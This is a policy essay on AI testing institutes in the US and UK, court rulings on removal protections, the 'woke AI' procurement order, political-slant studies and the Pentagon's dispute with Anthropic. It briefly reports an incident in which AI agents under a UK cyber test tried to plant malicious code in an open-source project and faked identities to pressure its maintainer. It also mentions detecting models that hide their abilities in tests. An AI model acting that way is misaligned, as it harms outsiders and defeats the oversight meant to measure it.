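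The centre and its British counterpart also tested the cyber skills of another Chinese model and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). So either the June instruction covered only American models, or officials relaxed it within weeks.

Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

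### The move towards the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Two weeks later the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed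 to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in which two former officials described the White House arrangement as informal. Critics feared officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

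These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the critics predicted interference but did not report any. But the White House official conceded the main fact, that the centre's leaders were to work more directly for the president's staff.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in the same week as the American one and also placed it under a minister, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither institute had legal power to demand models from developers. Both parent departments also promote the AI industry, so the British institute had no better formal protection than the American one.

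In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The British government wanted to separate its institute from arguments about censorship, and the American government wanted the same for its own a few months later.

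The British institute has kept publishing, and its first report on trends in frontier AI came out in December 2025. By late 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and developed ways to detect models that hide their abilities during tests, according to UK AISI. Its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

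UK AISI's most telling publication is an incident report from August 2026. During one of the institute's own cyber tests, AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The institute published the report even though the incident embarrassed two companies it relies on for access and was awkward for the institute itself, whose test had harmed outsiders.

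| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Permanent director since July 2026 | None (as of November) | Not affected by the US changes |
| Publications since June 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models, guidance | Assessment of a Chinese model, incident report on American models |

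Britain has less to lose from publishing bad news about American models, since its economy depends less on Anthropic and OpenAI than America's does. A trusted institute also gives British ministers influence abroad, so they have a reason not to interfere with it. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work after it showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. A finding that embarrassed the British government would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

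### What the new names changed

Britain's institute received a narrower remit with its new name, but it continued to research subjects that people would normally call safety. In 2025 it developed a test for early signs that models could copy themselves, and published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

When the centre was renamed CAISI in 2025, it also gained new duties towards industry and against foreign regulation, which matter more than the name. The 2026 name changed nothing in law. Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Burns was removed, reports were halted and Fall resigned while the centre was still called CAISI.

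The second American renaming did some harm because it made the centre's name partisan. Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy", while Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using it. State officials who write to the centre now have to take a side when they address it.

Renaming the American institute may also have saved its testers' jobs. A government that disliked the word "safety" could have closed the institute in 2025, but the new name let the government keep most of the same tests without seeming to continue Biden's policy.

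### How a testing body loses independence

A government can make a testing body less independent without falsifying any tests, most easily by choosing its director. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models. If the government rules out one company's former staff because of a quarrel with that company, it has fewer candidates to choose from, and those who remain learn which associations could count against them. Leaving the post empty can also weaken the centre's independence, because an acting head who already runs NIST has little time to defend the centre in a dispute with the White House.

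A small budget limits how much a testing body can find out. The American institute started with $10 million in 2024, and the centre still had $10 million a year in late 2026, although companies had by then moved from chatbots to agents that work for hours and take longer to test. Even the better-funded British institute limits its testing, and has published a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. A testing body that is short of money may also welcome help from the industry it tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, and the centre could use the money, but it should not owe its budget to a company whose models it tests.

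Officials who control which test results are published can mislead people even if every published word is true. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw and the centre's tests always find it. If the centre publishes every result, a tested model with no reported flaw has none. If officials suppress half of the bad results, one in nine models with no reported flaw is in fact flawed. This also hurts developers of sound models, because readers can't tell their models from those whose flaws were suppressed.

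A reporting line can influence a result without anyone ordering a change. Staff who know that a presidential adviser will read their draft may soften it before he asks. An informal line is worse than a formal one because it leaves no record of who approved what. If a report on an American model is never published, Congress may be unable to find out whether the testers, the commerce secretary or the White House held it back.

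The centre also depends on companies, because under a voluntary agreement a developer can offer less time or access to a tester whose findings it dislikes. The British institute believes that developers keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous, and they also get free expert help in finding flaws. In the United States, developers also have reason to fear the government after its June order against Anthropic. Closeness to the White House may therefore make the centre less dependent on companies but more dependent on the president.

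Control over publication probably matters most, because outsiders who can read and repeat the tests can object when a government interferes in other ways. NIST's history supports this. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, found that a battery additive called AD-X2 was useless, and the manufacturer complained to politicians. In 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, told the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Scientists protested, a National Academy of Sciences committee examined the evidence and backed the bureau, and Astin kept his job.

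Anyone could buy AD-X2 and try it in a battery, but outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model themselves. If the centre doesn't publish its results, they may not know there is a finding to defend.

### The case for direction by elected leaders

Defenders of the White House arrangement can argue that the centre's work now goes beyond ordinary measurement, because a finding that a model can break into hospital computers affects intelligence, defence and diplomacy. If such a finding were published, a hostile government could learn which model to steal, or criminals which one to use. Testers may not know what the intelligence agencies know about those threats. Voters can punish a president who misjudges the threats, but they can't remove a tester who does. The president also has to decide quickly whether to restrict a model, which is difficult if the experts work for a department that coordinates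 badly with his staff.

This is a good argument for letting elected leaders choose what the centre tests, see the results first and withhold dangerous details. It is a much weaker argument for letting them control the results. The two officials disagreed about how bad a harmful release would be, but both needed to know that the chance of harm was 3 per cent. To make that choice well, a president needs testers who will report the 3 per cent even when he would prefer a lower figure.

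Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with what the centre has published. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 and run it without its developer's safeguards, so a report that it is good at cyber tasks could help them at least as much as a similar report on a closed American model. One possible defence is that a report on a Chinese model warns American buyers, whereas a report on an unreleased American one could show rivals what is worth stealing. That would justify delaying some reports until after release, or removing details, but not withholding every finding about a model already on sale.

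Intelligence analysts already work under a similar compromise. They serve the president and keep secrets, but federal law says their assessments should be objective and "independent of political considerations". The law has not prevented disputes. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council had contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence, and critics accused her of the same.

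A similar rule for the AI centre would therefore need someone outside the White House to check it. The centre could send its full results to the congressional intelligence committees, which include members of both parties, and publish a summary unless the president gave those committees written reasons for withholding it. The president would still make the final decision about a dangerous model, but could not hide the evidence from the committees.

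## Legal limits on independent agencies in the United States

For most of a century, Congress could protect officials from the White House by creating an independent agency, whose heads a president could dismiss only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. This was stronger protection than making officials report to committees. An AI regulator with that protection could have halted a dangerous model against the president's wishes. The Supreme Court ended this option on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

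### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. The statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these faults and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued over her dismissal.

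The lower courts sided with her because a precedent covered the same agency and the same statute. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the executor. It reasoned that the commission exercised no part of the president's executive power, because it mainly filled in the details of laws for Congress and helped judge cases. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

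In 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the FTC executes the law when it issues binding rules, judges companies in its own hearings and sues them in federal court. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Since no president can execute every law alone, Roberts reasoned, the officials who help must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. When the president can dismiss any of these officials, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a commissioner with a protected job makes a bad rule, voters have nobody to punish, because they didn't elect the commissioner and the president can truthfully deny responsibility.

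Roberts also denied that removal protection had ever taken agencies out of politics. Commissioners who do not fear the president still depend on Congress, so protecting them tends to give Congress more influence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, added that policymaking by technical experts "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". Rudner made a similar point about scientists, but neither point establishes who should make the trade-offs.

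Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution nowhere gives the president an unlimited power of removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had agreed to keep some decisions at a distance from party politics. In her view, elected politicians should decide how to balance accountability against stability and impartial administration. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC under the old rule, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. She warned that without removal protection, other safeguards fail too. A president can get around a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the other party, and by the time of the ruling the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

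Roberts's argument is stronger for decisions about how much risk to accept than for findings of fact, because voters can't blame a president for suppressing a test result they never hear about.

### Why the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her job for the time being. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and the Court held that Cook was first entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it, which a social media post demanding her resignation did not provide.

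The government accepted that Congress may protect the Fed's governors, but Justice Clarence Thomas did not. Roberts responded to him by citing the history of the national banks. In 1791, the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton, who designed it, feared that the mere suspicion of political meddling would ruin its credit. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the bank's successor, the Second Bank of the United States. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition and may keep its protection.

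Hamilton also wanted directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which is close to the modern economic case for an independent central bank. But the Fed's exception rests on its historical predecessors as well as on that reasoning, so a new agency with equally good reasons for independence but no such predecessor may not qualify. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority against Slaughter, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Fed's own protection is also partly uncertain. The justices did not fully define "cause", and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that Trump could try again to remove a governor.

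### Could an AI regulator claim the same exception?

The Fed is the only exception so far, and the Congressional Research Service expects courts to look for Founding-era counterparts when other agencies seek an exception. The nearest counterpart to an AI testing body may be the board that Congress set up in 1792 to check the metal in the new Mint's coins, because it measured something that people could not easily measure for themselves. Roberts discussed that board and concluded that the president could remove its members at will, which counts against an exception for an AI testing body.

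Congress might instead give the job to the Fed, but the Supreme Court warned in a footnote that its ruling does not endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Fed can presumably keep supervising banks that use AI, as part of its existing work. Halting a model because it helps attackers hack hospitals has very little to do with monetary policy.

An AI regulator would therefore fall under the general rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Any body that can stop a company from releasing a model does that. Congress can still create such a body and require the Senate to confirm its head, but the president could dismiss the head at any time. This would apply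 to the head of the Office of AI Security in Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The July version would stop a president from using export controls to bypass the commerce secretary, but not from firing a secretary who refused to suspend a model or to lift a suspension. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest existing parallel, is on Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to lose their independence.

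This weakens a promise to halt dangerous models but doesn't make it worthless. In the earlier example, where safety work costs a developer 1 and a halt costs it 10, the work is worth doing if the developer thinks the chance of a halt is above 10 per cent. Developers would therefore still have reason to do the work even if they expected the regulator to hold firm and keep the job only one time in five. The promise fails if developers are nearly certain that the president will step in, or if safety work costs almost as much as a halt.

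### The Federal Trade Commission's work on AI

The FTC can act against AI companies because its ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices covers nearly every business. Its earlier AI work mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). On 1 July 2026, two days after the ruling, the commission proposed a policy statement aimed instead at companies that distort their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The statement cites Colorado's revised AI law as one that could force companies to distort answers in this way, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

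Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had instructed the commission to explain within 90 days when federal consumer law overrides them, as Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The statement came almost four months late. EPIC (2026) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, say the commission has no authority to displace these state laws, and the foundation also objects on free-speech grounds (EFF, 2026). The commission concedes that its founding statute has no clause expressly preempting state law, according to Branch (2026) in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*.

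The ruling accounts for only part of this. Trump gave the instruction six months before the Court ruled, and a full commission with three Republicans could have adopted the same statement by three votes to two. But both votes for the proposal came from Republicans, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. Two Democratic commissioners would have seen the draft and could have published a dissent setting out its legal weaknesses. The ruling lets any later president run the commission without members of the other party. A Democratic president could dismiss the Republicans in 2029 and drop the statement, and AI companies would then face reversals like those carmakers have faced on emissions.

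The change also affects companies that want to slow AI development together. Such an agreement among competitors could break competition law, so some have asked the federal government for an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubts the sincerity of companies that seek an exemption while asking for more safety rules. Even a sympathetic chair could offer little, because the next president could install someone who wanted to prosecute, so companies that want lasting permission will need a statute.

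### Protections inside the executive branch

Congress can still set an agency's voting rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajorities. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. The president's party can't misuse the commission on its own. But if the president fires the two minority members, the remaining three can't act at all. If models are legal unless the commission halts them, a president who opposes halts gets what he wants. If developers need a licence before release, the same firings would block every new model, and the president would have to bargain with the Senate over replacements. So whether a model can be sold when the agency does nothing matters more than the number of votes required.

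Duties to publish should also survive, because the Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies do their work. A statute could require the government's AI testing centre to publish every result within 60 days, with dangerous details removed, and let outsiders sue if it did not. That would make it harder to stop reports the way the administration did in June 2026. Officials could still classify the results or simply not run the test. Legal duties can also go unmet when nobody is left to perform them. A 1990 law requires a national climate assessment every four years, but in April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the several hundred people working on the next one.

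Civil service law protects the staff who would run the tests. Managers normally need a reason to fire them, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. This makes it harder to punish a tester for an unwelcome finding, but presidents can reclassify jobs as policy positions, which lack these protections. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule did this to tens of thousands of jobs. The president can probably now dismiss the board's members too.

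The Court left open whether staff protections are constitutional. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the ruling invites challenges to them. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks the ruling's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Roberts's argument about a chain of command supports that view, but the Court did not overrule its 1886 decision upholding protection for some lower-ranking officers.

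### Advisers, states and auditors

An advisory body has a better legal claim to protection from dismissal because it gives no orders. Congress could appoint a panel of scientists for fixed terms, give it access to unreleased models and require it to publish its advice. A president could still ignore the advice, but the public would be more likely to notice. Panels are easier to replace when an executive department appoints them. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. A president could not dismiss a panel at the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts helped save Astin's job in 1953, but the panel would still need funding and someone willing to give it access to the models.

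State regulators are also protected from the president, because no federal official can fire them. In New York, officials in the Department of Financial Services will oversee AI developers and have real enforcement powers. However, Congress could preempt those powers, and the FTC's statement is an attempt to weaken some state laws without Congress. Governors can replace state officials, so this arrangement protects regulators more from national politics than from state politics. State regulators usually cannot see classified tests.

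Private auditors don't hold federal office, so the president can't fire them. If a law guarantees them access to a developer's models and records, they can find problems that the government would rather not look for. But a developer may hire the least demanding auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while Enron was paying it more for consulting than for auditing. A state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on all developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, a Commerce Department official would license the organisations that judge whether safety precautions are adequate, so a president could pressure them through their licences.

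### Experts who work for Congress

The ruling expressly lets Congress create independent bodies to help with its own work. These bodies can investigate and report but cannot enforce the law. A congressional body could estimate the risk from an AI model, but an official who answered to the president would have to decide whether to halt it. The body would need the developer's cooperation or a subpoena, and the White House could refuse to share intelligence.

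It is less clear whether the president can fire the head of a body that serves both Congress and the public. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, a day after her office published a draft report questioning some uses of copyrighted works to train AI. Her office belongs to the Library of Congress, but it also registers copyrights, which looks more like executing the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has let her keep working while she sues and has not decided whether the dismissal was lawful. A body that only wrote reports would have a stronger case against removal by the president.

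### The Office of Technology Assessment

A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress for more than twenty years on subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. When all twelve voted, approving a study took seven votes, so neither party could do it alone. But either party could block a study if its members voted together, which would be a serious weakness in a body that tested AI models made by that party's donors.

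The balanced board did not make the office neutral at first. Board members placed their own staff there, and Republicans complained that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair, treated the office as his own. Later directors hired on merit and had the work reviewed by outside panels that included both industry and its critics.

The office's reports described several policy options and their likely consequences but generally did not recommend one, so members of both parties could use them. For example, a 1983 study found little evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose.

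Leaving out recommendations did not always prevent a fight. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused. Carter's judgement was technical, but it clearly reflected badly on the president's favourite programme. A finding that a leading American AI model was unsafe would cause similar trouble, however neutrally the testers wrote it up.

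Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut its own spending. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, let them show that they were cutting their own budget first. Critics said its reports took too long, repeated work done elsewhere and leaned towards Democrats. Its defenders included Republicans, notably Amo Houghton, a former head of the glass company Corning, who persuaded the House to keep a smaller version. The final budget paid only for shutting the office down, and it closed in September 1995.

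The critics were right that the office was slow. Many of its studies took more than a year, and a study of AI models that took that long would describe products that companies had already replaced. Their complaints about the quality and value of its work were weaker. Half the board was Republican, and some of those members fought to save the office, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of bias. The Congressional Research Service was a poor substitute because it mostly summarised existing research. Closing the office also saved very little, whereas its defenders say a single study of the Social Security Administration's computers had saved $368 million.

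But Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment and kept other offices, and good work doesn't explain the difference. The Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974, has annoyed both parties for decades with its estimates of what bills would cost. It survives partly because the budget process relies on those estimates, so Congress would have to replace it if it closed. No vote depended on a report from the Office of Technology Assessment. Its balanced board protected its reports from either party, but an ordinary majority could still cut its funding. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law that created it.

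An AI testing office for Congress would be safer if the law gave it a role like the Congressional Budget Office's. For example, the law could require the commerce secretary to obtain the office's published estimate of a model's risk before suspending the model or clearing it for release. The estimate could not bind the secretary, because in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the comptroller general, who answers to Congress, dictate spending cuts to the president. But a secretary who cleared a model despite an unfavorable estimate would have to do so publicly.

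## Government demands on what AI models say and do

A government can influence AI models by choosing which ones to buy, as well as by deciding which ones companies may release. The Trump administration used its buying power in two disputes. In July 2025 it set conditions on the political slant of models that federal agencies buy. In early 2026 it tried to bar Anthropic from federal and military work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Both disputes were about design choices or terms of use that developers had decided without the government, and they support Langdon Winner's view that such choices distribute authority.

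### The order against "woke" AI

In February 2024 Google's Gemini model produced pictures of Black Vikings and a female pope. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The company apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months. Trump cited the episode, without naming Google, in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI models.

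Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

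The order does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else. It states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But Trump clearly hoped for a wider effect, since at the signing he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

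In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Companies seeking contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, Mondaq reports. Fiddler AI, which sells AI-monitoring software, explains in *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* that suppliers must comply to be eligible and to be paid, and that an agency can end the contract of a supplier that doesn't. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office acts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

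The rules are milder in practice than Trump's language suggests. Hickok (2026) objects that they let vendors evaluate themselves and require little scrutiny of existing contracts. A company that documents its tests can probably satisfy the rules without changing its model.

Critics also object that the government claims to abolish a political test while imposing its own. The only ideology the order names is DEI, which the president's opponents support. A later president could keep the same clause and replace DEI with climate denial. Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's, which warned that careless use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". Trump's supporters can answer that Biden's order was political too, because it treated unequal results as a fault for developers to correct. They can also say that any buyer may ask for an accurate product, and that AI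 images of Vikings should be historically accurate under any president.

This defence works best if the condition applies only to what the government buys. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require groups to adopt a government policy as their own in order to receive federal money for fighting AIDS. A condition on government purchases may still affect the public, because a developer that trains one model for everybody may find it cheapest to release the version the government wants. But it doesn't have to, since a developer can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

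### Evidence of political slant

The complaint about slant has some support from voters of both parties. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then made about 180,000 assessments of paired answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats, but both saw it in the same direction. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people rated them as less slanted.

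Developers have published better results from their own tests. In November 2025 Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on opposite sides of an issue, such as essays for and against a policy, and had a model judge whether both requests got equally good help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. The main judge was Anthropic's own model, which is a weakness, although it did not rank Anthropic's model first.

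A month earlier OpenAI had tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from several political angles. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

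These results don't contradict Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A model can write equally good essays for and against gun control and still lean one way when asked whether gun control works. Newer models have replaced the ones in all three tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### Choosing a midpoint

To measure slant, a tester has to decide where the middle is, and the result can depend on who judges the answers. Suppose that, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Democrats place the neutral point at −3 and Republicans place it at +3. An answer at −1 then looks 2 points too far right to Democrats and 4 points too far left to Republicans. In a sample split evenly between the parties, the average rating of that answer is 1 point too far left. If 70 per cent of the sample are Democrats, the average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4, or 0.2 points too far right.

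An answer at −5 looks too far left to Democrats by 2 points and to Republicans by 8, so changing the share of each party in the sample wouldn't reverse the result. Democrats also perceived a left slant, which is good evidence that many answers were to the left of what most Americans consider neutral. It doesn't show that the answers were wrong, and British or Brazilian respondents might put the middle somewhere else.

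The midpoint between voters' views can also be inaccurate. In 2010, for example, most Democrats thought the effects of global warming had begun and most Republicans did not. A model that aimed for the middle would have treated the question as open, although scientifically it was not. Supporters of nuclear power could similarly object to a model that was noncommittal on whether coal kills more people than nuclear power does. The order's two principles can conflict on such questions, and an agency then has to decide which one prevails.

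Testing a model with pairs of opposing requests avoids having to place its answers on a scale, but someone still has to choose the pairs. Most people would want equal help with essays for and against a higher minimum wage, but far fewer would want it for essays on whether vaccines cause autism. People also disagree about which issues should be treated like the minimum wage and which like vaccines.

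*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, accepts that true neutrality is impossible but argues for approximating it. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques at three levels. For a single answer, a model might decline to take a side, set out several reasonable views or be open about its own leaning. For a whole system, a developer might apply one standard to every political question and disclose how it does so. Across all the models in use, neutrality could come from having models that lean different ways.

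Each technique has a drawback. A model that declines to discuss tariffs can't help a voter who wants to know whether they raise prices. Diversity works only if people consult more than one model, and they may instead choose one whose answers match their views. But an agency that bought several models and let its staff compare them would not need an official definition of neutrality, an advantage the order does not mention.

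### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval. These limits caused no trouble at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

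That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to the country.

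Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the armed forces. The formal finding followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the assessment of its risk, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

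Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government mainly argued that no supplier should have a veto over operations. Michael warned that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved, and said its executives had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that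 Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by two to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
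| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Effect | Set aside that designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain |

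In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model after the department installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, but she left the department free to buy from another supplier.

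The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

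Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, it does not cover a restriction that a supplier openly writes into a contract. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and becoming a national security threat.

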